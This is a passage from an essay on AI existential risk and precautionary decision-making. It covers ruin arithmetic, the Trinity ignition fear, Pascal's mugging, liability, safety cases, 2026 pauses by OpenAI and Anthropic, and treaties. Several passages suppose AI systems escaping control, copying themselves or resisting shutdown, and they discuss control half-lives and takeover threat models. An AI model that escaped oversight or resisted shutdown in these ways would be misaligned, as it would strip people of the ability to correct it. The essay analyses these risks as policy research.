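3. The other options could have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

The fourth condition rules out fantasies, and Hopster reports that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else about precaution seem to accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor might say that AI does not meet it, since they expect people to keep control.

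People will disagree most about the second condition. The gains from AI may seem small to someone who is healthy and comfortable, but not to someone dying of a disease that AI could cure. So Gardiner's conditions may hold for some of those affected and fail for others, and the rule doesn't settle whose view should count.

Critics have also disputed that any single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture it better than Gardiner's principle does. The philosopher Martin Peterson claims that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent when stated precisely. Stewart (2025) discusses his argument in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

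Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a compromise that counts every outcome but gives the bad ones extra weight. Her example is a student choosing between music and law. Success as a musician would be worth 10 to him, and he has a 10 per cent chance of it. Success as a lawyer would be worth 1, and he has a 99 per cent chance of it. Failure at either is worth nothing. Music has a slightly higher expected value, at 1 compared with 0.99 for law. A cautious student might square the probability of success before multiplying, which gives law a value of 0.98 and music 0.1.

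Buchak thinks that both students are reasonable. But in her view, someone who chooses for other people without knowing how much risk they would accept should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Launching superintelligence would mean making such a choice for eight billion people. Suppose the present is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the launch has a 50 per cent chance of success. Under ordinary expected value, the launch is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 2. For a cautious chooser who squares the probability, success must be worth more than 4. This kind of caution means a gamble needs a larger payoff, but it doesn't rule the gamble out, and the calculation still needs a probability.

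### Ruin

A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but if he loses all of it, he has to leave the table, even if his next hand would have been a good one. Taleb and colleagues call the second kind of loss ruin. Mathematicians describe it as an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stops there.

Small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If each exposure has probability $p$ of ruin and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin after $n$ of them is

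$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a risk of 1 per cent taken 100 times, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Times taken | Total risk at 1% each | Total risk at 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

Each decision may look reasonable alone, since the hundredth risk is no bigger than the first. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to AI and proposes measuring safety by a "control half-life", the time by which there is an even chance that people have lost control. If each exposure carries a 1 per cent risk of losing control, that point comes after 69 exposures. The paper notes that wise policy might make the exposures less frequent.

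Taleb and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to ruin. Because ruin is permanent, they treat the harm as infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite gain. They would require whoever proposes a dangerous action to show with near-certainty that it is safe, but only where the harm could spread everywhere and never be undone. In their view, this includes genetically modified crops, which can cross-breed with wild plants and could not be recalled, but not a meltdown at one nuclear power station, because the damage stays fairly local.

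Many people will find that verdict on crops excessive. It depends heavily on which things are judged able to spread without limit. An AI system that copied itself from one computer to the next would seem a clearer case than a maize plant.

The claim that ruin is infinitely bad has its own problems. Humanity will die out eventually, so a catastrophe destroys something vast but finite. And if the harm were infinite, a 1 per cent risk and a 50 per cent risk would both have infinite expected harm, so the calculation would give no reason to prefer the smaller risk.

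The arithmetic of repeated risks doesn't depend on infinity, but repeated exposure makes ruin certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If a 1 per cent risk halves with each exposure, as the chance of ending the dictatorship halved with better surveillance, the total risk stays below 2 per cent.

### The Trinity test

Before the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, some of the physicists had to consider whether it might end the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the worry to 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took it to the physicist Arthur Compton.

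The bomb would make the air around it extremely hot. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air faster than it escaped, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists therefore had to compare how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as light.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's first alarming calculations. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, then calculated again and found no danger, even when they assumed very high temperatures. Their report, LA-602, still mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and it called for further work because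 the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The famous limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of disaster was above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

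Probably no one calculated such a figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. He infers that Compton probably did state the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck. Bethe rejected the number altogether. In a published reply quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Time reported that he had earlier told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely".

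The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which calls the story apocryphal, gives it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high.

Under Jonas's principle, the physicists could go ahead only if there was no risk to humanity at all. Bethe believed they had shown this. Compton, if Buck reported him correctly, believed they had shown only that the risk was very small, in which case Jonas's principle would have required them to stop.

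Expected value gives a different answer. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on a typical day. Someone who counted only living people could have accepted that limit if the bomb was likely to end the war even a day sooner, but it would have been harder to justify for someone who also counted every later generation.

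The physicists could know little about whether the risk of ignition was below Compton's limit, because it depended on the chance that their calculation was flawed. The same laboratory made its mistake about lithium nine years later. If a sound calculation ruled out ignition completely, and a flawed one left a one in a thousand chance of it, the formula for flawed arguments gives the total risk. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the risk was one in a million, which Compton would have accepted, but with a one in a hundred chance it was ten in a million, and he would have called off the test.

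Gardiner's second condition had also become easier to meet by the day of the test. Compton had compared the danger with slavery under the Nazis, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. The bomb might still shorten the war with Japan, a smaller gain than saving the world from Hitler.

The United States and other countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since Trinity. If each had carried an independent three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere, the total risk would be about 0.6 per cent. But the risks were not independent, because a bomb of a given size either can ignite the air or can't. When Trinity left the atmosphere intact, it removed most of the doubt about similar bombs, though not about the much larger ones that followed. The risks from different AI systems may not be independent either. If one system proves safe, people have less reason to fear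 another like it, but the risk from a far more capable system remains uncertain.

Almost none of the people whose lives were at stake had any say. The physicists were working in secret during a war, so they couldn't have held a public debate. But secrecy also limited the number of experts who could look for mistakes, and the government kept LA-602 classified until 1973. Those in charge of the test also paid little attention to its fallout, which reached hundreds of thousands of people downwind and probably caused several hundred cancers.

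Compton's limit is far stricter than any that the builders of AI now follow. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent is over 30,000 times that limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that officials in a race with a rival state might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. The physicists could also investigate their risk by calculating how fast hot air loses energy, whereas nobody has a comparable calculation for what a superintelligence would do.

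### Danger on both sides

Forgoing AI could also be catastrophic. For example, an engineered virus might kill everyone because people had refused to build an AI system that could have designed a vaccine. If precaution forbids any choice that might end humanity, it seems to forbid both building AI and not building it.

Sometimes the dangers of acting and not acting cancel out. Dropping a pencil might in theory start a chain of events that destroys the world, but so might holding on to it, and nobody has a reason to think one more likely than the other. Ord and colleagues use this example to explain why their formula doesn't prohibit everything. This reasoning doesn't help with AI, because people can describe plausible ways for either choice to end badly.

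Comparing the dangers requires numbers. Suppose that building AI carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction but would lower the risk from everything else from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The total risk is about 6 per cent with AI and 3 per cent without it, so a cautious person wouldn't build it. If the other dangers came to 10 per cent without AI, the same person would build it. Bostrom's maxipok rule makes this comparison explicit, but a precautionary rule that tries to do without probabilities provides no way to make it.

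Precaution can still guide the choice of when to build superintelligence. A society that waits this year can build it next year, but it can't undo a launch that kills everyone. Waiting loses this advantage if an equally irreversible danger is likely to arrive first.

### Pascal's mugger

A stranger stops you in the street and says that unless you hand over your wallet, he will use magic to kill a quadrillion people in another world. He is almost certainly lying. But if you allow even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, refusing leads to 1,000 deaths on average, and he can always raise that figure by threatening more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. It suggests that anyone who makes decisions by multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses can be persuaded to do anything.

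*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends the principle that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence people should need before taking a warning seriously. It argues that Pascal's mugger is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer works well for a government deciding about AI as a whole, but less well for a single donor or researcher, whose efforts might lower a 5 per cent risk by only one part in many billions.

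One remedy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, this protects people from the mugger. But it also makes them vulnerable to repeated risks. If people ignore every risk of one in a million or less and take a million independent one-in-a-million risks, their chance of ruin is again 63 per cent.

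### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty goes beyond choosing a threshold. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability reduced by another 0.1 per cent of its value, and you accept again. After 50,000 such trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

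Every trade looked like an improvement, yet together they exchanged a guaranteed year for almost nothing. A theory is *timid* if it implies that you should refuse at some point, even though the next ticket offers vastly more for a tiny extra risk. It is *reckless* if it implies that you should take even the last ticket. A theory that avoids both must reject the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of these three features.

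The paradox also works with losses. The sequence starts with one certain death, and each step multiplies the number of deaths by ten while lowering the probability by 0.1 per cent. Each step seems to make things worse. If so, it is better to let one person die for certain than to accept a practically zero chance of an unimaginable number of deaths. Anyone who rejects that conclusion but keeps the third principle must think that at some step a tenfold increase in deaths does not outweigh a very slight drop in probability.

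Timid views usually put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the badness of suffering has such a limit, since another year of agony doesn't seem less bad when many others came before it. Timid views also make the right choice depend on remote facts. On such a view, a government might need to know how many people had lived in distant galaxies before deciding how much to spend on preventing a pandemic here.

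Reckless theories value any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite good. If someone weighs moral theories by their probability, even slight confidence in a reckless theory can determine what she does.

Many AI researchers put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, far above one chance in 10²¹, so a government can take the danger seriously without deciding between timidity and recklessness. Most donors can also avoid the choice if they count only living people. A gift that lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion saves 0.8 of a life on average, which the donor can compare with what the same money would do for a hospital. If she also counts the 500 trillion future people of Sagan's estimate, the gift saves 50,000 lives on average, and she has to decide how far to trust a probability that small.

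## How responses must differ when failure cannot be repaired

A government that takes a 5 or 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe seriously cannot rely on most of the tools it uses against other dangers, because they work after the damage is done. Victims sue, insurers pay, engineers study the wreckage, and voters demand new laws. None of this works if everyone is dead or has permanently lost power.

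### Lawsuits and insurance

A company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them. That reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company owns, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose an AI company has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, removing that risk is worth $800 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A company of that size can lose at most $1.5 trillion in court, so the threat of lawsuits would justify spending only $15 billion to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Even that overstates the incentive, because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. The managers have some reason to be careful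 because they would die too, but each of them risks only their own life.

Governments usually step in when a disaster is too big for companies to cover. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments would also be unable to pay damages for an existential disaster. He discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to make companies pay extra for smaller accidents that are warnings of larger ones. If an AI system escaped from a test and did $1 million of damage, and one in 10,000 such escapes would cause a $100 billion disaster, a court could add $10 million to the damages. Trout doubts that this would work, because it has no precedent, may be unconstitutional, and would leave juries mostly guessing at the odds. He adds that a company might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research.

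He would instead charge developers a fee before each training run, based on the run's danger. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If 30 per cent of experts put a risk above some level, but the experts had predicted on average that only 10 per cent would, those who gave that answer would be paid. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the agency could ignore a company's own answer when setting its fee.

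The fees would help to pay for safety research. Since every developer benefits from such research, each is tempted to let the others fund it. Trout would therefore add public money under a formula that favours projects with several backers:

$$\text{total funding} = \left(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2}+\cdots\right)^2$$

Here each $c$ is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives $100, the project gets $100. If four give $25 each, it gets (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400.

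An agency can collect a fee before a catastrophe, whereas nobody would be alive to collect damages after extinction. But a fee equal to the expected harm from a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be $800 trillion, which no company could pay. The agency would have to charge far less than that, or the fee would amount to a ban.

Private insurers can't cover extinction either, but they could help with lesser catastrophes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) explains that an insurer can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. But insurance can also make customers more careless, because the insurer will pay, and insurers who compete for business sometimes set their prices too low. Trout proposes requiring the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers. He works for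 an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

American law required nuclear plants to pay the government for cover against large accidents. The fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators paid no less for running a plant more carefully. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout still takes nuclear power as a model in other respects. He would make AI developers liable for certain catastrophes even if they had done nothing wrong, but cap what they owe so that insurers could afford to cover it.

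### Accidents and public protest

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in regular service, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people on board. British engineers put another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal cracked. They found that repeated flights had weakened the fuselage, and manufacturers built later aircraft differently. This was possible because people who weren't on board could investigate the crashes and act on what they learned. After an extinction there would be no investigators, and after a permanent takeover by AI any remaining investigators couldn't use what they learned.

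People can learn some of the same lessons from smaller failures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that every leading AI company should act as if the break-in at Hugging Face had happened to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could still study that accident. But what they learn from a near miss mostly applies to failures that resemble it, and the fatal failure may be of a different kind.

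Public anger also tends to follow a disaster. A smog in December 1952 killed at least 4,000 Londoners, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. With AI, voters would have to act on a forecast, and some politicians are asking them to. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The incidents of 2026 make such a bill easier to argue for, which may be the most useful thing protesters can gain from a small disaster.

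### Thresholds and safety cases

People can decide in advance what would make an AI system too dangerous to build or use. They have to set this threshold well short of the point of no return, because tests are imprecise and a system may become more capable between tests.

The law so far does little of this. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it does not let the state block a model. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The model would also have to do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping from control. These thresholds are far below extinction, so the definition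 covers many events that could serve as warnings. But it leaves out gradual disempowerment and most of the harms on the accumulative route, because they involve no single incident.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a stricter system. According to UA.News, they want to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the cap in stages as safety methods improve. Before each stage, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough, starting by showing that people could see and understand what the model was doing.

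To measure intelligence they suggest perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a one in two chance has a perplexity of 2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only capability. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

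$$G = C_{\text{AI}} - C_{\text{control}}$$

They stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A ceiling on $C_{\text{AI}}$ alone might be too low if control is improving quickly, or far too high if it isn't.

Engineers call the sort of proof that OpenAI has in mind a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Requiring a safety case moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. The developer has to show that the system is safe, so the work stops if nobody knows, whereas it would otherwise go ahead unless the regulator could show that the system was dangerous.

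A safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that many of those involved had assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Anyone writing a safety case for an AI model would be under similar pressure to assume the model was safe if their employer had already spent billions on it.

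### Auditors inside the laboratories

Outsiders are more likely to notice such errors if they can see what employees see. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices. A month later METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, which few people outside the company could have known.

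Amodei compares these embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside some banks, but bank supervision can fail even when supervisors find the problem. American supervisors knew about serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time. The government guaranteed the deposits, so nobody lost their savings. Nobody can offer a similar guarantee for an AI system that escapes control, so somebody must have the power to stop the work when an auditor finds a problem.

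Amodei wants the law to provide that power. Under his proposals, detailed in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models, and regulators could block their training, release or internal use. The rule about internal use matters because a dangerous system can do harm before it is released. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states could demand more. Illinois passed its own audit law in 2026, but American states cannot send auditors into Chinese laboratories.

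### Pauses

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Yicai, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026). Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (reported by Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026, and others). The company said no incident had prompted the delay. It moved staff from improving its models to making them safer.

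Neither company stopped everything. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued at Anthropic and will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has done enough. Amodei says the company will wait longer if he isn't satisfied, but he describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

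He also proposes that each time a leading company trains a much more capable model, it wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. The aim is to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

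Such waits might delay superintelligence less than they seem to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new system delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. They are short because researchers can keep working with the best system they already have, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on one model of a process nobody has seen, but the explanation is plausible. A rule that limited the training of new systems would not have this weakness.

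### Treaties and ways back

A pause in one country may only let another catch up, so Amodei also wants governments to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from causing a war, but it doesn't commit either country to developing AI more slowly.

Countries have given up dangerous technologies before. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. Cremer and Kemp credit a 1976 treaty against such methods with curtailing further research, and they use the case to argue against the common assumption that nobody can stop a technology. But changing the weather was never very effective as a weapon, so it was easy to give up. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and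 then secretly expanded its programme. AI is probably at least as tempting as biological weapons. Large data centres are easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, though inspectors would still have to work out what the computers inside were doing.

People can also try to keep their decisions reversible. A developer can switch off a dangerous model that exists only on its own computers, but it can't recall a copy that thieves have taken. Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, and by the end of November it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is real progress, but the company had been building very capable AI on systems with those problems.

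The same idea applies outside the laboratories. A city that lets AI run its water supply could keep engineers who know how to run it by hand, and have them do so for a day every month. This would cost money for years without visible benefit, so a city short of funds might give it up.

The most ambitious proposal is to design the AI system itself so that people can reverse course. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, suggests that a superintelligence should treat human beings as ends in themselves. If people ordered it to shut down, it would do so without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself to survive. This would be an excellent rule, but getting a superintelligence to follow it reliably would require solving most of the problem first.

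### Why stopping alone can seem useless

A company that believes AI might kill everyone may still keep building it, because stopping alone might do little to reduce the risk. In an invented example with two equal companies, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both carry on, 9 per cent if one stops and 2 per cent if both stop. A company that stops alone gives up its whole business to lower the risk by one percentage point. Each would gain if both stopped, but neither wants to go first. If the more careful company is the one that stops, the risk might even go up.

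Anthropic reasons in roughly this way. It had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei still calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

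If that is right, six weeks is a substantial sacrifice, and Anthropic made it without waiting for others. OpenAI also paused alone. So a company can slow down by itself despite rivalry, although weeks are much easier to give up than years.

AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei's September essay therefore proposes three steps. First, each company would accept embedded evaluators, who could confirm that it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that they could check compliance. Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier", which was also the title of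 an open letter in July.

His November essay turns the plan into principles for a law, which would cover risk assessments, compulsory tests, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and capability thresholds. The law would apply only to companies at the frontier, and they could still be sued for damage. No company would have to be the first to stop, at least within one country, because they would all have to stop at the same time.

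Some critics suspect self-interest behind such plans. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching the AI debate closely and mostly distrusts the industry. Jensen Huang opposes a slowdown, but he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train new models. Since almost everyone who knows the industry well has something to gain from one answer or the other, their arguments should count for more than their motives.

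Others think Anthropic is making the race worse. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up the race to superintelligence.

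### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at coping with AI than restrict who can build it. They doubt that restrictions would last, because many people know how to build advanced models and the cost keeps falling. They also think restrictions would make the world more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, hospitals, banks and governments will all rely on the same few models, and a flaw in one model will affect many of them at once.

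Resilience means limiting damage where it would occur. A language model can't always tell whether an email it is helping to write is fraudulent, but an email service can block suspicious messages whoever wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour protecting whistleblowers, requiring incidents to be reported, and using AI to find security flaws before criminals do.

These are good policies even for someone who expects a catastrophe. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, a society with more spare capacity could survive a shock that would otherwise destroy it. Resilience helps less if the first serious failure leaves nobody to recover, or leaves machines in control of the recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that risk because they think such a failure very unlikely. Reporting incidents takes little effort and is useful whichever side is right, so the two sides disagree mainly about measures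 that one of them thinks have drawbacks and no benefit, such as blocking a training run.

### Emergency powers

A government that tries to prevent extinction may also do great harm. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which rulers use a crisis to take emergency powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and its surveillance continued for years. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp see little evidence that this made anyone safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for how severe each disaster was. Governments may use more powers when things are going badly, so this is weak evidence that the powers cause deaths.

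The threat of extinction could justify almost any measure to prevent it. Bostrom considers a world in which a single person could destroy civilization with an easily made weapon. One of his remedies is to have everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could stop a crime before it happened. Cremer and Kemp reply that dangerous technologies mostly come from armies, large companies and powerful states, the same institutions that would run the surveillance.

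This is a strong objection to watching everyone, and AI makes it stronger, since a permanent world dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. The objection is weaker against inspecting AI companies, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, and a government can supervise a few dozen buildings without following citizens around. If people could train such models at home, the choice would be much harder.

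Cremer and Kemp think simple bans on a technology may work better than surveillance, and that citizens' assemblies should help decide which risks are worth taking. Experts often complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, so ordinary people may be willing to restrain AI. Governments could also give any new powers an expiry date, as Trout suggests for his insurance scheme. Legislators would then have to vote again, in public, to keep them.

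### The doomed rock climber

Safety work might make a catastrophe worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk, she will climb higher first and the fall may kill her, so giving it to her would be wrong.

The argument about AI has the same form:

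1. A serious safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the results are likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in the form of an argument that people should not make AI safer. The argument implies that it would be better to let a failure happen soon, where a failure is an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They challenge anyone who dislikes this conclusion to say which premise is false.

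The third premise has some support. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings of their answers. This training made chatbots polite and useful enough to sell to millions of people, and the revenue helped pay for more powerful models.

A simple calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of harm, and the harm grows by 20 per cent a year. Let $p$ be the chance of a failure in each year, if none has happened before. The expected harm from the first failure is

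$$p + 1.2\,p(1-p) + 1.2^2\,p(1-p)^2 + \cdots = \frac{p}{1-1.2(1-p)}$$

If the yearly risk $p$ is 50 per cent, the expected harm is 1.25. If safety measures halve $p$ to 25 per cent, the expected harm doubles to 2.5.

But this assumes that the danger lasts forever, which makes failure certain. Suppose it lasts only five years, because by then people have either learned to build AI safely or agreed to stop. The sum ends after five terms, and the expected harm is 1.15 without the safety measures and 1.02 with them, since they raise the chance of avoiding failure altogether from 3 to 24 per cent.

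Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could become safe enough to escape in this way. Safety depends on the fallible people who write the rules and the code. It also requires precision, which gets harder to improve the further it advances, whereas causing harm requires none. Even if AI improved people's defences as fast as it became more dangerous, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for catastrophe. These are good reasons to think that failure is likely but not certain, and the calculation shows that the difference between the two matters greatly.

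They give similar reasons for doubting that people could limit the damage once a failure had begun. A failure can be easy to cause even when its spreading effects are nearly impossible to contain. They make an exception for measures that both help prevent a failure and limit its damage, just as handles fixed to a rock face help a climber avoid falling and give her something to grab if she does.

Another reply is that the argument counts only the first failure. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can save only the village, the first successful attack will be on the town and will kill far more people. The police should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they point out that with AI nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway. The destruction of the village might frighten the town into protecting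 itself. They also consider whether a failure would teach people enough to prevent the next one, and answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This answer assumes that people will keep climbing, and they admit they have no knockdown argument against someone who thinks a bad enough fall would make people stop.

The argument is also much weaker against some responses to AI than others. Chalk helps the climber go higher, but a ban or a capability threshold limits how capable AI becomes. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their view. A short pause is harder to classify. If Anthropic decides, because of the safety work it does before January, to train a model it would otherwise not have trained, the pause will have worked like chalk.

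## Whether concern about extinction neglects present harm

An engineer who spends a year trying to keep AI from killing everyone does not spend it repairing biased hiring software. Many critics think that society as a whole is making a bad version of this trade. In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes them. The complaint combines three claims:

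- Talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms.
- It draws money and legislation away from them.
- It serves the companies that issue the warnings.

These claims need separate evidence. The public might stay just as worried about bias while the money to fight it goes elsewhere, and a company might profit from warning about extinction without drawing attention or funding away from present harms.

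### The argument from diverted attention

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) makes the case in a medical ethics journal. It begins with a Buddhist tale about a hare that is hit on the head by a fruit, decides that the earth is ending, and runs. Other animals join the stampede, and they would all have drowned in the sea if a lion had not stopped them.

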